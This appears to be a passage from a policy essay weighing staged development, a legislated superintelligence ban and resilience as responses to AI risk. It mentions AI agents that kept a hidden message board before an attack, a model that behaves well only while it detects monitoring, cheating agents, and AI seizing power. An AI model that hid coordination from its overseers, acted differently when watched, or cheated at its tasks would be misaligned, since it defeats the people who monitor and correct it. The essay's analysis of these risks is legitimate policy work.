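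**Staged development.** Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause but wants developers to produce evidence of safety as they go. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His plan depends on a more hopeful view of testing, since evaluators would have to recognise a dangerous model before it had a real chance to do harm.

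Ninety days is far too short to establish a safety record. By the rule of three, 90 days without a catastrophe rules out only rates above about 12 a year. The wait would be more useful for following up warning signs. OpenAI's team saw the message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and METR published its findings four weeks after its investigators first arrived. A 60-day wait would leave time for such an investigation if someone took the first sign seriously. Waiting would do little about a model that behaves well for 90 days because it detects monitoring.

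Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The case for a ban is strongest if tests can't reproduce a situation in which an AI has a real chance to seize power, and if nobody could recover from the first failure. Supporters of a ban can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that an AI takeover has no usable base rate, but they disagree with them about the burden of proof, which a ban places on those who would build the technology.

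Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objects that the bill is much too broad. A ban on superintelligence alone would avoid this problem, but it would do nothing about cheating agents or faults in today's models, and little about terrorists who use those models. As with Yampolskiy's proposed ban, the value of such a ban depends heavily on how large the risk is.

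Resilience and staged development both work better if dangerous models make small, visible mistakes before large ones, as OpenAI's agents did in May. A more capable model might have kept its message board hidden. Of the three plans, only a ban doesn't depend on someone finding the board.
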